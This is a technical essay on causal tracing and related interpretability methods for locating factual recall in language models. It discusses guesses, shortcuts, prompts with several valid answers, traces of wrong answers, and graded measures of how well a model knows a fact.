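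### Cutting attention to the subject

The noise in causal tracing can put a model into unusual states, so it helps that the 2025 version includes an experiment without noise. Saynova and colleagues used a method from Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) that prevents the prompt's last position from attending to chosen earlier positions. They blocked this attention in GPT-2 XL in windows of nine layers and measured the percentage drop in the traced answer's probability.

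| Kind of text | Largest drop, attention to the subject blocked | Largest drop, attention to other earlier tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | about 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guess | about 40% | about 50% |
| Generic text | about 7% | about 50% |

Geva and colleagues had reported drops of 60% for the subject and 45% for other tokens, using facts they selected mainly because the model answered correctly. The 60% is halfway between the figures for exact recall and for guesses, and Saynova and colleagues think the earlier result probably averaged over both.

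The larger drop for exact recall is hard to attribute to its higher probabilities, because the same change in log-odds causes a larger percentage drop for an unlikely answer than for a likely one. Lowering the log-odds by 1 takes an answer from 60% to about 36%, a relative drop of 41%, but it takes an answer from 2% to about 0.7%, a relative drop of 63%. If recalled facts and guesses depended on the subject equally and differed only in probability, the guesses should have shown the larger drop, but their drop was half as large. The attention experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference in mechanism than the peak heights in the tracing maps.

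The 40% for guesses means that GPT-2 XL does use the subject's name when it guesses, perhaps because "Kollektiv" looks more Russian than English, even though the map has no clear peak at the name. These guesses fit the late-only pattern. A substantial total effect is therefore not enough to show that a model knows a fact. Generic text is closer to the no-effect case, since blocking the subject changed the predictions by only 7%. Normalising hides how small this effect is, so the map for such text can still show a prominent late peak.

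For shortcuts, blocking attention to the subject had little effect on average, but this average also combines two different responses that partly cancel. Blocking clearly raised the probability of answers that followed from the wording and slightly lowered the probability of answers that followed from the name. The largest drop for shortcuts was about 20%, apparently from blocking attention to tokens outside the subject, although the paper is unclear on this point.

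The slight drop for name-based answers is a bit odd, because those answers are supposed to depend on the name. Information about the name may first move to the words in between, such as "a citizen of", and reach the last position from there. Blocking only the direct route would then miss it. Saynova and colleagues say these low figures need closer study.

They also decoded what the attention and MLP sublayers write at the last position, and counted how often the top decoded token was already the model's answer. For exact recall, this happened more often than in the earlier work. For guesses, it happened much less often, and the answer tended to appear only further down the list of decoded tokens. They suggest that in a guess, the late MLP layers gradually raise the probability of an answer that no earlier step has singled out.

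Shortcuts had by far the highest rates, mostly in MLP layers at the last position. The paper's abstract therefore describes both shortcuts and guesses as depending on late MLP layers, even though the tracing map for shortcuts has no decisive site. These findings are compatible because decoding detects where the answer becomes readable, while causal tracing detects which states carry the information that the noise removed. If the answer follows from "has a citizenship of", the noise removed very little, so the map can be flat even when another method finds a fairly definite place where the answer arises.

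### Probability or type of answer?

The model tends to predict recalled facts with higher probability than the other three kinds of text, and Park and Jo found that causal tracing localises facts more sharply when the model predicts them confidently. The differences between the maps could therefore partly reflect probability rather than mechanism, which would weaken the case for using the maps to distinguish recall from guessing.

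The main maps use the most probable predictions of each kind. In GPT-2 XL, the 1,000 prompts kept for each kind were about 76% of the exact-recall collection, but only 30% of the guesses and 12% of the shortcuts. Selecting the most probable guesses should have made them more like the recalled facts. In Llama 2 7B, the selection kept 18% of the recalled prompts and 34% of the guesses, which could have had the opposite effect. The maps support the same conclusions in both models, so the selection alone is unlikely to have produced the difference between guesses and recalled facts. However, the published maps of guesses show only those that the model rated most likely.

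Saynova and colleagues repeated the traces with the least probable predictions. In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, effects at the prompt's last token were larger than in the high-probability set. The raw effects, however, were much smaller. The vertical axis of the plot for the GPT-2 XL mixture ends at 0.15 for likely predictions and 0.006 for unlikely ones. For Llama 2 7B, the limits are 0.20 and 0.020. Axis limits are only a rough guide to the peaks, but a difference this large is expected when effects are measured on a probability scale.

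The makeup of the low-probability mixture is slightly uncertain. The caption for GPT-2 XL lists the usual 330, 340 and 330 prompts, but the labels on the separate plots list 400 recalled facts, 400 shortcuts and 200 guesses. Even if the labels describe the mixture, it would contain fewer guesses than the high-probability one, so extra guesses could not explain the larger late effects and the puzzle would remain.

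A large late peak is thus a sign of guessing in one comparison and of low probability in the other. Saynova and colleagues suggest that their stability criterion may be imperfect, or that models may handle unlikely answers differently whatever their source. The first explanation is plausible because the criterion uses ranks. An answer with a probability of 2% counts as confident if it is in the top three for every paraphrase, which can happen when the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many answers. Some of the least probable "recalled" facts may therefore be weak associations that happen to be stable and correct.

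The second explanation would be a bigger problem for causal tracing. If a model stores a fact but gives it little weight on a particular prompt, and the trace then shows mainly the late site, the map would look like that of a guess. A clearer test would compare recalled facts and guesses that have the same clean probability in the same model. Until someone does that, the position of the peak is more reliable than its height, because the probability scale mainly affects the height. The late peak for guesses is therefore probably not just an effect of scale.

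### Where the sorting can go wrong

Because the subjects in the shortcut collection are invented, the model cannot be recalling the requested fact. But most shortcuts that matter in practice involve real people and places, and a model may have stored something about them even if it has not stored the requested fact. It has stored nothing about an invented name like Serok Nuvrome. The missing peak for shortcuts may therefore be partly a result of using names the model has never seen, and shortcuts about real subjects may look more like recall.

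The invented subjects also give a way of measuring how well the filters work. Any stable answer about someone who doesn't exist must have a source other than memory of that person, so a perfect set of filters would flag all of them. For GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 stable answers that no filter flagged. Setting those beside the 8,352 that they kept with one type of cue, about 17% escaped. (This ignores answers with several types of cue, which they discarded.)

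Some of the escaped answers have an obvious origin. GPT-2 XL linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. It also linked "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. More than half of the cases (938) came from the relation "is the capital of", which the name filter doesn't check because it covers only birthplace, place of death and citizenship.

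In the Schopenhauer example, the answer comes from a stored fact about somebody else. It is still a shortcut by the definition used here, because the model can't know anything about Nina. But retrieving "philosophy" from "Schopenhauer" may well use the same middle layers as ordinary recall, and a trace might show a peak there. Saynova and colleagues excluded these answers, so their shortcut map can't show whether this happens.

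The same leaks can let shortcuts into the exact-recall collection. The page-view threshold there gives some extra protection, but little for subjects just above it. Thomas Ong passes with 1,418 views, and Ong is a common surname in Singapore. In another printed example, "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", the Japanese word "Shibuya" strongly suggests the answer, "Japan", and the name filter doesn't apply to a genre of music. GPT-2 XL may have memorised both facts, but the labels don't establish that it did. Shortcuts in this collection would probably weaken the average peak for exact recall, so the true contrast between recall and shortcuts could be larger than the published one, unless those shortcuts resemble the Schopenhauer case.

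Guesses also differ from recalled facts in several ways at once. Their subjects are more obscure, their answers are unstable rather than stable, and they are often wrong, while the recalled facts are always correct. The two groups have different maps, but the design can't show which of these properties is responsible. Unstable answers about famous people would help to separate the properties, but PrISM leaves such cases out.

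The facts also cover only seven relations: birthplace, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of foundation and being the capital of somewhere. All but field of work have places as answers. Nearly all the prompts begin with the subject, and all end where the answer should start, so the results may not apply to questions or to sentences that mention the relation first. The three models are old and small by the standards of 2026. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the largest model has 13 billion parameters.

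### Wrong answers that resemble recall

A later study covers one of the missing cases, wrong answers about real and often famous subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual prompts. To measure how much each wrong answer depended on the subject, they blocked attention from the subject and calculated how far the model's output distribution shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. An example is "Chicago" as the birthplace of Barack Obama, who has strong links with the city but was born in Honolulu. Of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated.

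When Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states at the subject, layer by layer, the output changed in a similar pattern for associated errors and correct answers. It changed much less for the other errors. Unlike causal tracing, their method did not restore clean states, but it examined the same positions.

Part of the similarity comes from how they sorted the errors. They acknowledge that their attention results were expected, because they had used attention blocking to define the groups, and they present corrupting the subject states as an independent check. It seems only partly independent, because both interventions remove information about the subject. The length of the model's internal vectors is a cleaner comparison because measuring it requires no intervention. At the subject's position, the vectors for associated errors were about as long as those for correct answers, while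 those for unassociated errors were around 5% shorter in LLaMA's middle layers, a small difference but consistent with the other results.

Neither popularity, measured by page views, nor the probability of the answer could separate the associated errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues scored each measure on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For LLaMA, page views scored 0.48 and probability scored 0.49. The same measures scored 0.87 and 0.86 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers. Page views are therefore a reasonable way to exclude guesses about obscure subjects, as PrISM does, but they can't exclude answers that come from a strong association with a famous subject.

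PrISM counts only correct answers as exact recall, which removes the wrong answers of this type, but it can't remove correct ones that a model reaches in the same way. For instance, a model might name the city most often mentioned with a person, and that city might happen to be the birthplace. Such an answer would be stable, correct and about a popular subject, and none of the three filters is designed to catch it. If its map has an early peak, as the resemblance in LLaMA and Mistral suggests it might, the peak is evidence that the model used something it had stored about the subject, but it doesn't show whether the model had stored the relation in the prompt.

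## What happens when a prompt has several valid completions?

Both "England" and "Essex" can truthfully complete "Haydn Bendall is originally from". A model's next-token probabilities add up to one, so each true completion reduces the probability available for the others. A trace of "Essex" would measure only the probability assigned to "Essex", so the map could look faint even if the model had learned exactly where Bendall came from.

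### Where the probability goes

A prompt can leave four things open.

| What is open | Prompt | Acceptable continuations |
|---|---|---|
| The type of answer | Astrid Lindgren was born in | Vimmerby, Sweden, 1907 |
| Which of several true objects | One of the cities in China is | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou |
| The name of the object | Barack Obama was president of | America, the United States, the USA |
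| Whether the fact comes next | The Space Needle is in | Seattle, the, downtown |

The traced token's probability is a product of four factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(o) = P(\text{fact comes next}) \times P(\text{type}) \times P(\text{object}) \times P(\text{name})$$

In an invented example, a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" by stating the fact at once with probability 0.8. When it does, it names a country with probability 0.3. If it names a country, it gives Sweden with probability 0.95 and always writes it as "Sweden". The clean probability of "Sweden" is the product of the three, 0.23, and the total effect cannot exceed this, even though Sweden has a 95% probability once the model names a country.

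If noise on the name changes only the third factor, normalising removes this problem completely. Say the factor falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and a restoration brings it back to 0.50. The total effect is 20 points, compared with 85 for a fully specific prompt, but the normalised indirect effect is 0.47 for both. In practice, noise probably changes the other factors too, since a model that can't identify the name may be less likely to give a country or a year at all.

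"The Colosseum is in" can be completed with a city or a country. It is often easy to specify the type of answer by rewording the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of", and suggest patching between them to find what determines which attribute a model recalls. When several answers are correct, as with the cities of China, the model may have learned all of them but still has to rank one first.

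Names are a problem partly because of how they split into tokens. A model that would complete "president of" with "the United States" gives "the" a high probability at that position, so tracing "United" there measures a word that should come one step later. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, left out some years because of a related problem. GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens but always reads "1700" as one, so it shouldn't be expected to predict "00" after "17", even when 1700 would be correct. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* kept only single-token answers, which avoids splits but not synonyms. Adding up the probabilities of the complete names would deal with both, whereas adding up only those of their first tokens can count too much, because "United" also begins "United Kingdom".

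Ordinary text is the least informative competitor. "The Space Needle is in the" may continue with "heart of Seattle", so a high probability for "the" doesn't count against the model's knowledge. (Letting the model write on until it reaches the answer is one remedy.)

### Tracing the set of answers

When a prompt has several correct answers, an experimenter can add up their probabilities and trace the sum. Suppose there are four, each with a probability of 0.20 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.13 after a restoration.

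| | One answer | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Corrupted probability | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Restored probability | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Total effect | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Indirect effect | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Normalised indirect effect | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.04 | 1.47 |

The indirect effect for the set of four correct answers is four times that for a single answer, although the restoration is the same. Normalising removes the difference in this example because the four answers' probabilities rise and fall together. Using log-odds removes only part of it. The restoration raised each correct answer's logit by 1.47 relative to everything outside the set, so the set's log-odds rose by 1.47. A single answer's log-odds rose by less, because they also compare it with the other three correct answers, whose logits rose too.

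Normalising fails when the probabilities of the valid answers don't change together. Suppose the prompt asks for a city in France, and the clean run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 and three other French cities 0.15 each. With noise on "France", the model names famous cities instead, so "Paris" only falls to 0.20 while the other three fall to 0.01 each. The total effect is 5 percentage points for "Paris" and 47 for the whole set. A trace of "Paris" alone would look close to a no-effect map, and normalising it would run into the usual problem of dividing by a small total effect.

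Hanna and colleagues provide a real case of measuring a set. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 completes sensibly. With *YY* for the last two digits of the start year, they measured

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

which averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. They also compared just two years, the one after *YY* and the one before it, and there the gap was only 6.0 points. A trace of "33" alone would therefore probably have had about six points to work with. When they replaced the start year with one ending in "01" everywhere except along the paths they had identified as important, the probability difference was still 72.7%.

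The method is harder to apply to facts. A rule defines all the valid years, but a list of an actor's films or a country's cities will have gaps, and a correct answer missing from the list counts as wrong. A long list is practical for a grammatical task in *Beyond Patching*, which sums probability over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs instead of tracing "is" against "are".

### Restoring only the type of answer

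A larger set of valid completions makes it easier to mistake the recovery of an answer type for the recovery of a fact. In the example, a restoration raised the combined probability of four correct cities from 0.20 to 0.52. Suppose it also raised that of four cities in other countries from 0.10 to 0.26. The correct cities would be twice as likely as the wrong ones both before and after the restoration, so it would have recovered only a tendency to name a city. If the wrong cities had instead fallen to 0.05, the ratio would have grown to about ten to one, and the restored state would have to carry some information about the country.

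The logarithm of this ratio is a safer measure than the difference in probabilities, which grows from 0.10 to 0.26 even when only the type returns. Hanna and colleagues' measure uses suitable wrong answers, since invalid years are also two-digit numbers, but it could rise in the same way if a component multiplied the probabilities of all two-digit numbers by the same factor.

Some components of language models promote answers of the right type without picking out the correct one. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8B and found attention heads that read mainly from the words expressing the relation. After "has the capital city", such a head raises the scores of many capitals without much preference for the right one. The MLPs partly do the same. Other heads read from the subject, and some extract "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt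 is about his country.

Causal tracing usually adds noise only to the subject, so heads that read from the relation should keep working in the corrupted run, and much of their contribution should cancel out. It is less likely to cancel out when the noise reaches the relation words through attention, or when the subject's name hints at the type of answer. The same may be true in larger models, where preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues suggest that these heads depend more on the subject.

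The position of a restored state matters too. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the state at the last token from one prompt into another in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, copying from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France mostly produced "French", so the relation transferred without the country. At the layer where this effect was strongest, it occurred in 79% to 86% of cases, while the answer from the copied prompt ("Japanese") appeared in at most 11%. The specific answer began to transfer 10 to 16 layers later than the relation. Copying the early-layer state at the token naming the country changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases. A gain from restoring a middle-layer state at the last token is therefore more likely than a gain at the subject to reflect the type of answer rather than the specific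 answer. Agarwal swapped prompts instead of adding noise, so this is indirect evidence about ordinary causal-tracing maps.

### Choosing a contrast answer

A logit difference needs a contrast answer that is false and of the same type. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* prints the example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the true answer and "Milan" as the contrast. That difference could grow because a restoration brought back "a US state", or just "somewhere in America". "Ohio" would be a stricter contrast. (The prompt is a weak test of recall anyway, because it contains the answer.)

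If the contrast is another correct answer, the logit difference can fail to show the effect of restoration. In the four-answer example, any two correct answers have equal probabilities in the clean, corrupted and restored runs, so the difference between their logits is zero in all three. The total and indirect effects are therefore both zero, and the normalised effect is undefined, even though restoration recovered more than half of the lost probability. An experimenter who draws contrasts at random from other answers to the same relation could choose a correct answer by accident.

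Chughtai and colleagues point out that a strict contrast, such as comparing "Mary" with "John", can show how a model selects between names but not how it comes to predict a name at all. For ambiguous prompts, it seems best to report the set of correct answers, a matched set of wrong answers, and the probability of everything else.

*Beyond Patching* calls logit difference ill-posed for facts with several valid completions and describes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as an alternative. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the clean one, so it needs no contrast answer. But it treats all shifts of probability alike, so a restoration can score well by recovering the probability of "the" without recovering any part of the fact.

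### How models list several answers

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied prompts that explicitly ask for more than one answer. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only the lists in which all three answers were correct.

| Task | Subjects | Llama lists kept | Mistral lists kept |
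|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

The low rates for songs and films partly reflect strict scoring. Yan and Jia matched titles exactly, so "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the reference list had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

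They first used early decoding, which passes the output of an attention or MLP sublayer directly through the model's final step for producing logits. This shows which tokens' logits the sublayer raises or lowers. They applied it at the last token before each of the three answers and tracked the first token of each answer and of the subject.

In the middle layers, attention mainly copied the subject to the last position. From the middle to the late layers, the MLPs promoted all three answers, including any that the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention suppressed the answers already given, and the MLPs reinforced this. The final layers then promoted the answers again, especially those not yet given. The model therefore seems to promote all the answers and then suppress those it has already given, rather than retrieve one answer at a time.

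Yan and Jia also ran causal tracing, adding noise to the subject in one experiment and to the earlier answers in another. They traced whichever answer the model was about to give. With noise on the subject, MLPs had their main effects in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last token, while attention peaked in the middle layers at the last token. The maps had clear peaks, with indirect effects reaching around 0.55 or above when averaged over both models and all three tasks.

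A question with many true answers can still produce a strong map. An average indirect effect of 0.55 means that the restored probability averaged at least 55%, so the models had mostly settled on one answer each time. Fixed instructions and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, probably helped. Tracing an arbitrary city from a reference list would not have had this advantage. If a model lists Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, it evidently knows all three, but "Guangzhou" may have a low probability when the list begins and a high one two steps later. Tracing it at the beginning could therefore give a weak map even though the model knows the fact.

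If the MLPs promote the whole set of answers and later layers choose among them, restoring a late state can make one answer more likely by changing the choice, with no new recall. A correct answer that already appears in the prompt may also have a low probability because the model is suppressing it. When Yan and Jia cut attention to the earlier answers, the MLPs promoted the remaining answers less. Because "Beijing" helps the model recall "Shanghai", adding noise only to "China" doesn't remove everything the model can use after the first answer.

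The mechanism is uncertain because early decoding is less reliable in early layers, and Yan and Jia used one prompt template for each model and task. They also acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate recalling an answer from amplifying one the model has already recalled. First tokens also don't distinguish some titles. Llama's list for Meryl Streep begins with *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. Both titles start with the token "The", so its logit can't show that one film was suppressed while the other was promoted.

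### Adding a date

Some prompts have several valid answers only because they leave out a condition. Cristiano Ronaldo has played for Real Madrid and Juventus, among others, so the right answer depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers took the state at the subject's last token from a run with one year and inserted it into a run with another.

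The logit of the first year's answer rose and that of the second year's answer fell, while the average for the subject's other valid answers hardly changed. The effect was largest in the middle layers. Since the other answers are of the same type, the state must have carried more information than "a football club". A general signal for the year doesn't explain the whole effect either, because a year component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of it. The year can therefore narrow down the answer at the subject itself. Information about the year also reaches the last position directly through attention, and noise on the subject's name would leave that route intact.

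By the same logic, the subject's state in a prompt without a year may support several clubs at once, and a trace of "Juventus" would then show only that club's share of the effect. Niwa and colleagues didn't test this, because all their queries name a year. No study appears to have traced the same facts in an ambiguous and an unambiguous wording and compared the maps, so we don't know how many flat maps ambiguity causes. A fair comparison would need several wordings of each kind, because rewording alone can move the recall site, as it did for Benz and colleagues' Space Needle prompts.

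### An open question or a missing fact?

When a model gives every answer a low probability, the prompt may have several correct answers, or the model may not know the fact. For example, a model might give 0.20 to each of four cities when prompted for a city in China, and 0.20 to each of four guesses when prompted for a stranger's birthplace. A list of correct answers distinguishes the two cases, because the correct answers' probabilities add up to 0.80 in the first and at most 0.20 in the second. Without a list, some other reference is needed.

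Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model as that reference. They illustrate the distinction with Sweden's largest lake. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so the spread comes from the text, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has largely one, so a model that hesitates probably lacks the knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. (Even the longer prompt isn't quite closed, because Vänern is also the largest lake in the European Union.)

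When a small model was unsure of the next token, they gave the same text to a much larger one, for instance LLaMA 65B to check LLaMA 7B. If the large model was nearly certain, they attributed the small model's doubt to missing knowledge. If it was also unsure, they attributed the doubt to the text. They then trained linear classifiers to predict this label from the small model's internal states alone. With chance again at 0.5, the classifiers scored above 0.9 on Wikipedia text and above 0.8 on other text, such as code. To keep the classifiers from relying only on how unsure the small model was, they trained separate ones for narrow ranges of its uncertainty. However, this version of the task left out borderline cases, which made it easier than real use would be.

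A second method needs no larger model and no training. Ahdritz and colleagues put a candidate answer into the context and repeated the prompt. They expected a model to copy the candidate more readily when it lacked the fact than when the prompt had several good continuations. This distinguished the two cases better than chance. It would be easy to try on a prompt with a faint causal tracing map, although they didn't test it for that purpose.

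Their labels are least reliable for obscure facts. If neither model has learned where someone was born, both will give uncertain predictions, and the method will attribute the uncertainty to the text even though the question has one definite answer. A stronger reference model would reduce these errors, but only for facts it has learned. The labels also leave out cases where the prompt is ambiguous and the model lacks the fact. "Haydn Bendall is originally from" could easily be one, because the prompt doesn't specify whether to name a country or a county, and GPT-2 XL may not have learned where he is from.

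## What can causal tracing show about a fact the model does not reliably know?

GPT-2 XL completed "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia", although the correct answer was "Berlin". Anyone tracing this prompt has to choose which token to follow. Saynova and colleagues followed "Russia", the model's own answer, which shows how the model produced the error. Tracing "Berlin" would instead follow an answer to which the model had likely assigned a low probability.

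### The correct answer or the model's answer

The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the two traces can differ. The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

| | "Berlin" (correct) | "Russia" (predicted) | Log ratio, Russia to Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.001 | 0.30 | 5.70 |
| Corrupted run | 0.002 | 0.05 | 3.22 |
| Restored run | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 4.79 |
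| Total effect | −0.001 | 0.25 | 2.48 |
| Indirect effect | −0.0005 | 0.13 | 1.57 |

The noise doubles the probability of "Berlin" in this example. When the noise obscures the name, the model may default to places that are common answers in general, such as Berlin. On any ordinary colour scale, the map for "Berlin" would be blank whether the model had never learned the fact or had learned it but failed to retrieve it for this prompt. If retrieval failed in the clean run, that run has no state containing the retrieved fact to copy into the damaged one.

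The trace of "Russia" has much more to measure. A peak at the name would mean that the model took something from the name that favoured Russia. That would explain the mistake but wouldn't locate a fact. A flat map would suggest that the wording produced the answer, or that no single state carried enough of the name's influence to produce a peak. Neither trace can test the diffuse storage hypothesis, which is about facts the model knows.

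### Tracing wrong answers

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, traced errors using the log ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's. They started with about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts from ParaRel, a collection that words each fact in several ways, and kept only relations with one correct object per subject. They took each model's most likely capitalised token as its answer.

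Before tracing, they sorted the errors by decoding what each MLP layer writes at the subject's last token. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it, and called this an extraction error. If it never ranked that high, they concluded that the model knew too little about the subject, and called this an enrichment error.

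| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The 1% rule is easy to pass. If layers were independent, a token with a random rank in each of 32 layers would pass at least once about 27% of the time. They aren't independent, so the real figure is probably lower. For Llama-2, the top 1% is 320 tokens, enough to include the names of most countries. A model that had identified the subject only as a place could therefore pass the test for many answers, so some of the extraction errors are probably cases of missing knowledge.

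For the traces, Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject and kept only the noise samples that made the model prefer the right answer to the wrong one. But the printed cut-off, a log ratio below 1, would also keep samples where the wrong answer is still up to 2.7 times as likely. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of copying. One passage describes copying states from the erroneous run into the noisy run, which would show what brings the error back, while another describes the reverse, which would show what removes it. These inconsistencies make it hard to say exactly what the effect sizes mean, though the broad pattern is clear enough.

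Most of the important states came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment errors, and from upper-layer attention at the prompt's last token for extraction errors. The first result counts against treating activity at the subject as a sign of knowledge, because Yu and colleagues attribute enrichment errors to a lack of knowledge. When the traced quantity involves a wrong answer, a strong effect at the subject may mean only that the model's representation of the subject led to the error.

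The maps cover only MLP outputs at the subject's last token and attention outputs at the prompt's last token. They leave out the late MLPs at the prompt's last token, where Saynova and colleagues found the main effects for guesses, so they can't confirm or contradict that finding.

The noisy run is also "truthful" only in a weak sense. Noise on a name can't supply a fact about what the name refers to, so it probably favours the right answer by removing a misleading association. Averaged over the three models, 55% of draws moved extraction errors towards the right answer, but only 14% did so for enrichment errors. The maps for enrichment errors therefore rest on a small and perhaps unusual selection of draws. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when making enrichment errors, but in their table these errors have slightly lower entropy (4.54 against 4.76), which would mean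 slightly more certainty.

Cheang and colleagues classed only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors as associated errors, in which the answer depended heavily on the subject, whereas Yu and colleagues classed 78% of Llama-2's errors as failures of extraction. The studies used different models, prompts and criteria. A correct answer can be decodable at the subject even when the model's wrong answer depends little on the subject, so the two studies' labels are not interchangeable.

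### Degrees of knowing

Whether a model answers correctly is only a rough guide to what it knows, because the same model may get a fact right in one attempt and wrong in the next. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this variation using ten prompts per question, each beginning with a different set of four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded one answer from greedy decoding and 16 answers sampled at random according to the model's probabilities, with a setting that favours likely tokens. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, adapted this method by setting numerical thresholds on 32 sampled answers.

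| Category | Gekhman and colleagues | Share of facts (PaLM 2-S) | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer right for all ten prompts | 24% | At least 85% of samples right |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer right for some prompts | 23% | 30% to just under 85% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, some samples right | 17% | Above 0 but under 30% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | No samples right |

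Zhou and colleagues illustrate their thresholds with two questions. When a model is asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, it answers "St. Louis" in 28 of 32 samples (87.5%), so the fact is highly known. When it is asked who won the 1974 World Series, it might be right in only 6 of 32 samples (about 19%), so that fact is weakly known.

The first example was correct in 28 of 32 samples, and 27 would have made it "maybe known". The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 72% to 95%, so a label near a threshold isn't very reliable. Whether a fact counts as "unknown" also depends on the number of samples. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer each time, 32 independent samples will all miss it about 19% of the time, but 160 samples almost never will.

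A single greedy answer can overstate or understate how reliably a model knows a fact. Suppose the correct answer, "Seattle", has a probability of 12% and no other answer has more than 10%. Greedy decoding always gives "Seattle", but sampling from the model's probabilities gives it only about one time in eight. If "Seattle" instead has 40% and "Portland" has 45%, greedy decoding is always wrong, even though sampling is right 40% of the time. An experimenter who traces only facts with a correct greedy answer would keep the first case and discard the second, although the correct answer has a much higher probability in the second.

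*Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Fang and Tang, 2025) compares one greedy answer with six samples and has categories for both cases. The examples in the prompt can also change the greedy answer. When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it answered Belmopan with some prompts and Punta Gorda, which is correct, with others.

These categories also predict how well the model answers after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on highly known facts and then tested it on other facts. It answered 98.7% of highly known facts correctly, 60.1% of maybe known, 9.0% of weakly known and 0.6% of unknown ones. No training mixture they tried raised accuracy on unknown facts above 3.2%. If the model had missed the unknown facts mostly because it misunderstood the questions, practice at answering questions should have helped more.

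Some labels may still reflect poor questions. For example, one fact labelled unknown is tested with the question "Where is Benedict located?", and the reference answer is "Hubbard County". The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Several places in the United States are called Benedict, and the question doesn't specify whether to name a state or a county.

Fang and Tang separate facts for which a model's sampled wrong answers vary from those for which it repeats the same wrong answer every time. In their comparison, models with higher accuracy were also more often consistently wrong. In five models, however, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 88% of the facts were highly known when the model's confidence in its greedy answer was at least 0.90. A high clean probability is therefore good evidence of knowledge on average, but when the traced token is the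 model's own prediction, researchers still have to check that it is correct.

A trace would be easiest to interpret for facts the model either knows well or does not know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps only highly known and unknown facts for fine-tuning and drops everything in between. The same selection would suit a comparison of causal-tracing maps, but it would leave the maps for half-known facts unexplained.

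### Stored but not recalled

Asking a question repeatedly shows whether a model can produce a fact, but a model that never produces it may still have encoded it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate encoding a fact from producing it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and let it continue. In a second version, they replaced the passage's last sentence with a direct question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's eight gradable responses were correct in either version.

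The test for knowing a fact was stricter. The model had to answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the object and two for the subject, and get each one right in more than half of its responses. Calderon and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the encoding test so that the model couldn't work out an answer it hadn't stored. They ran the knowledge test both with and without such reasoning.

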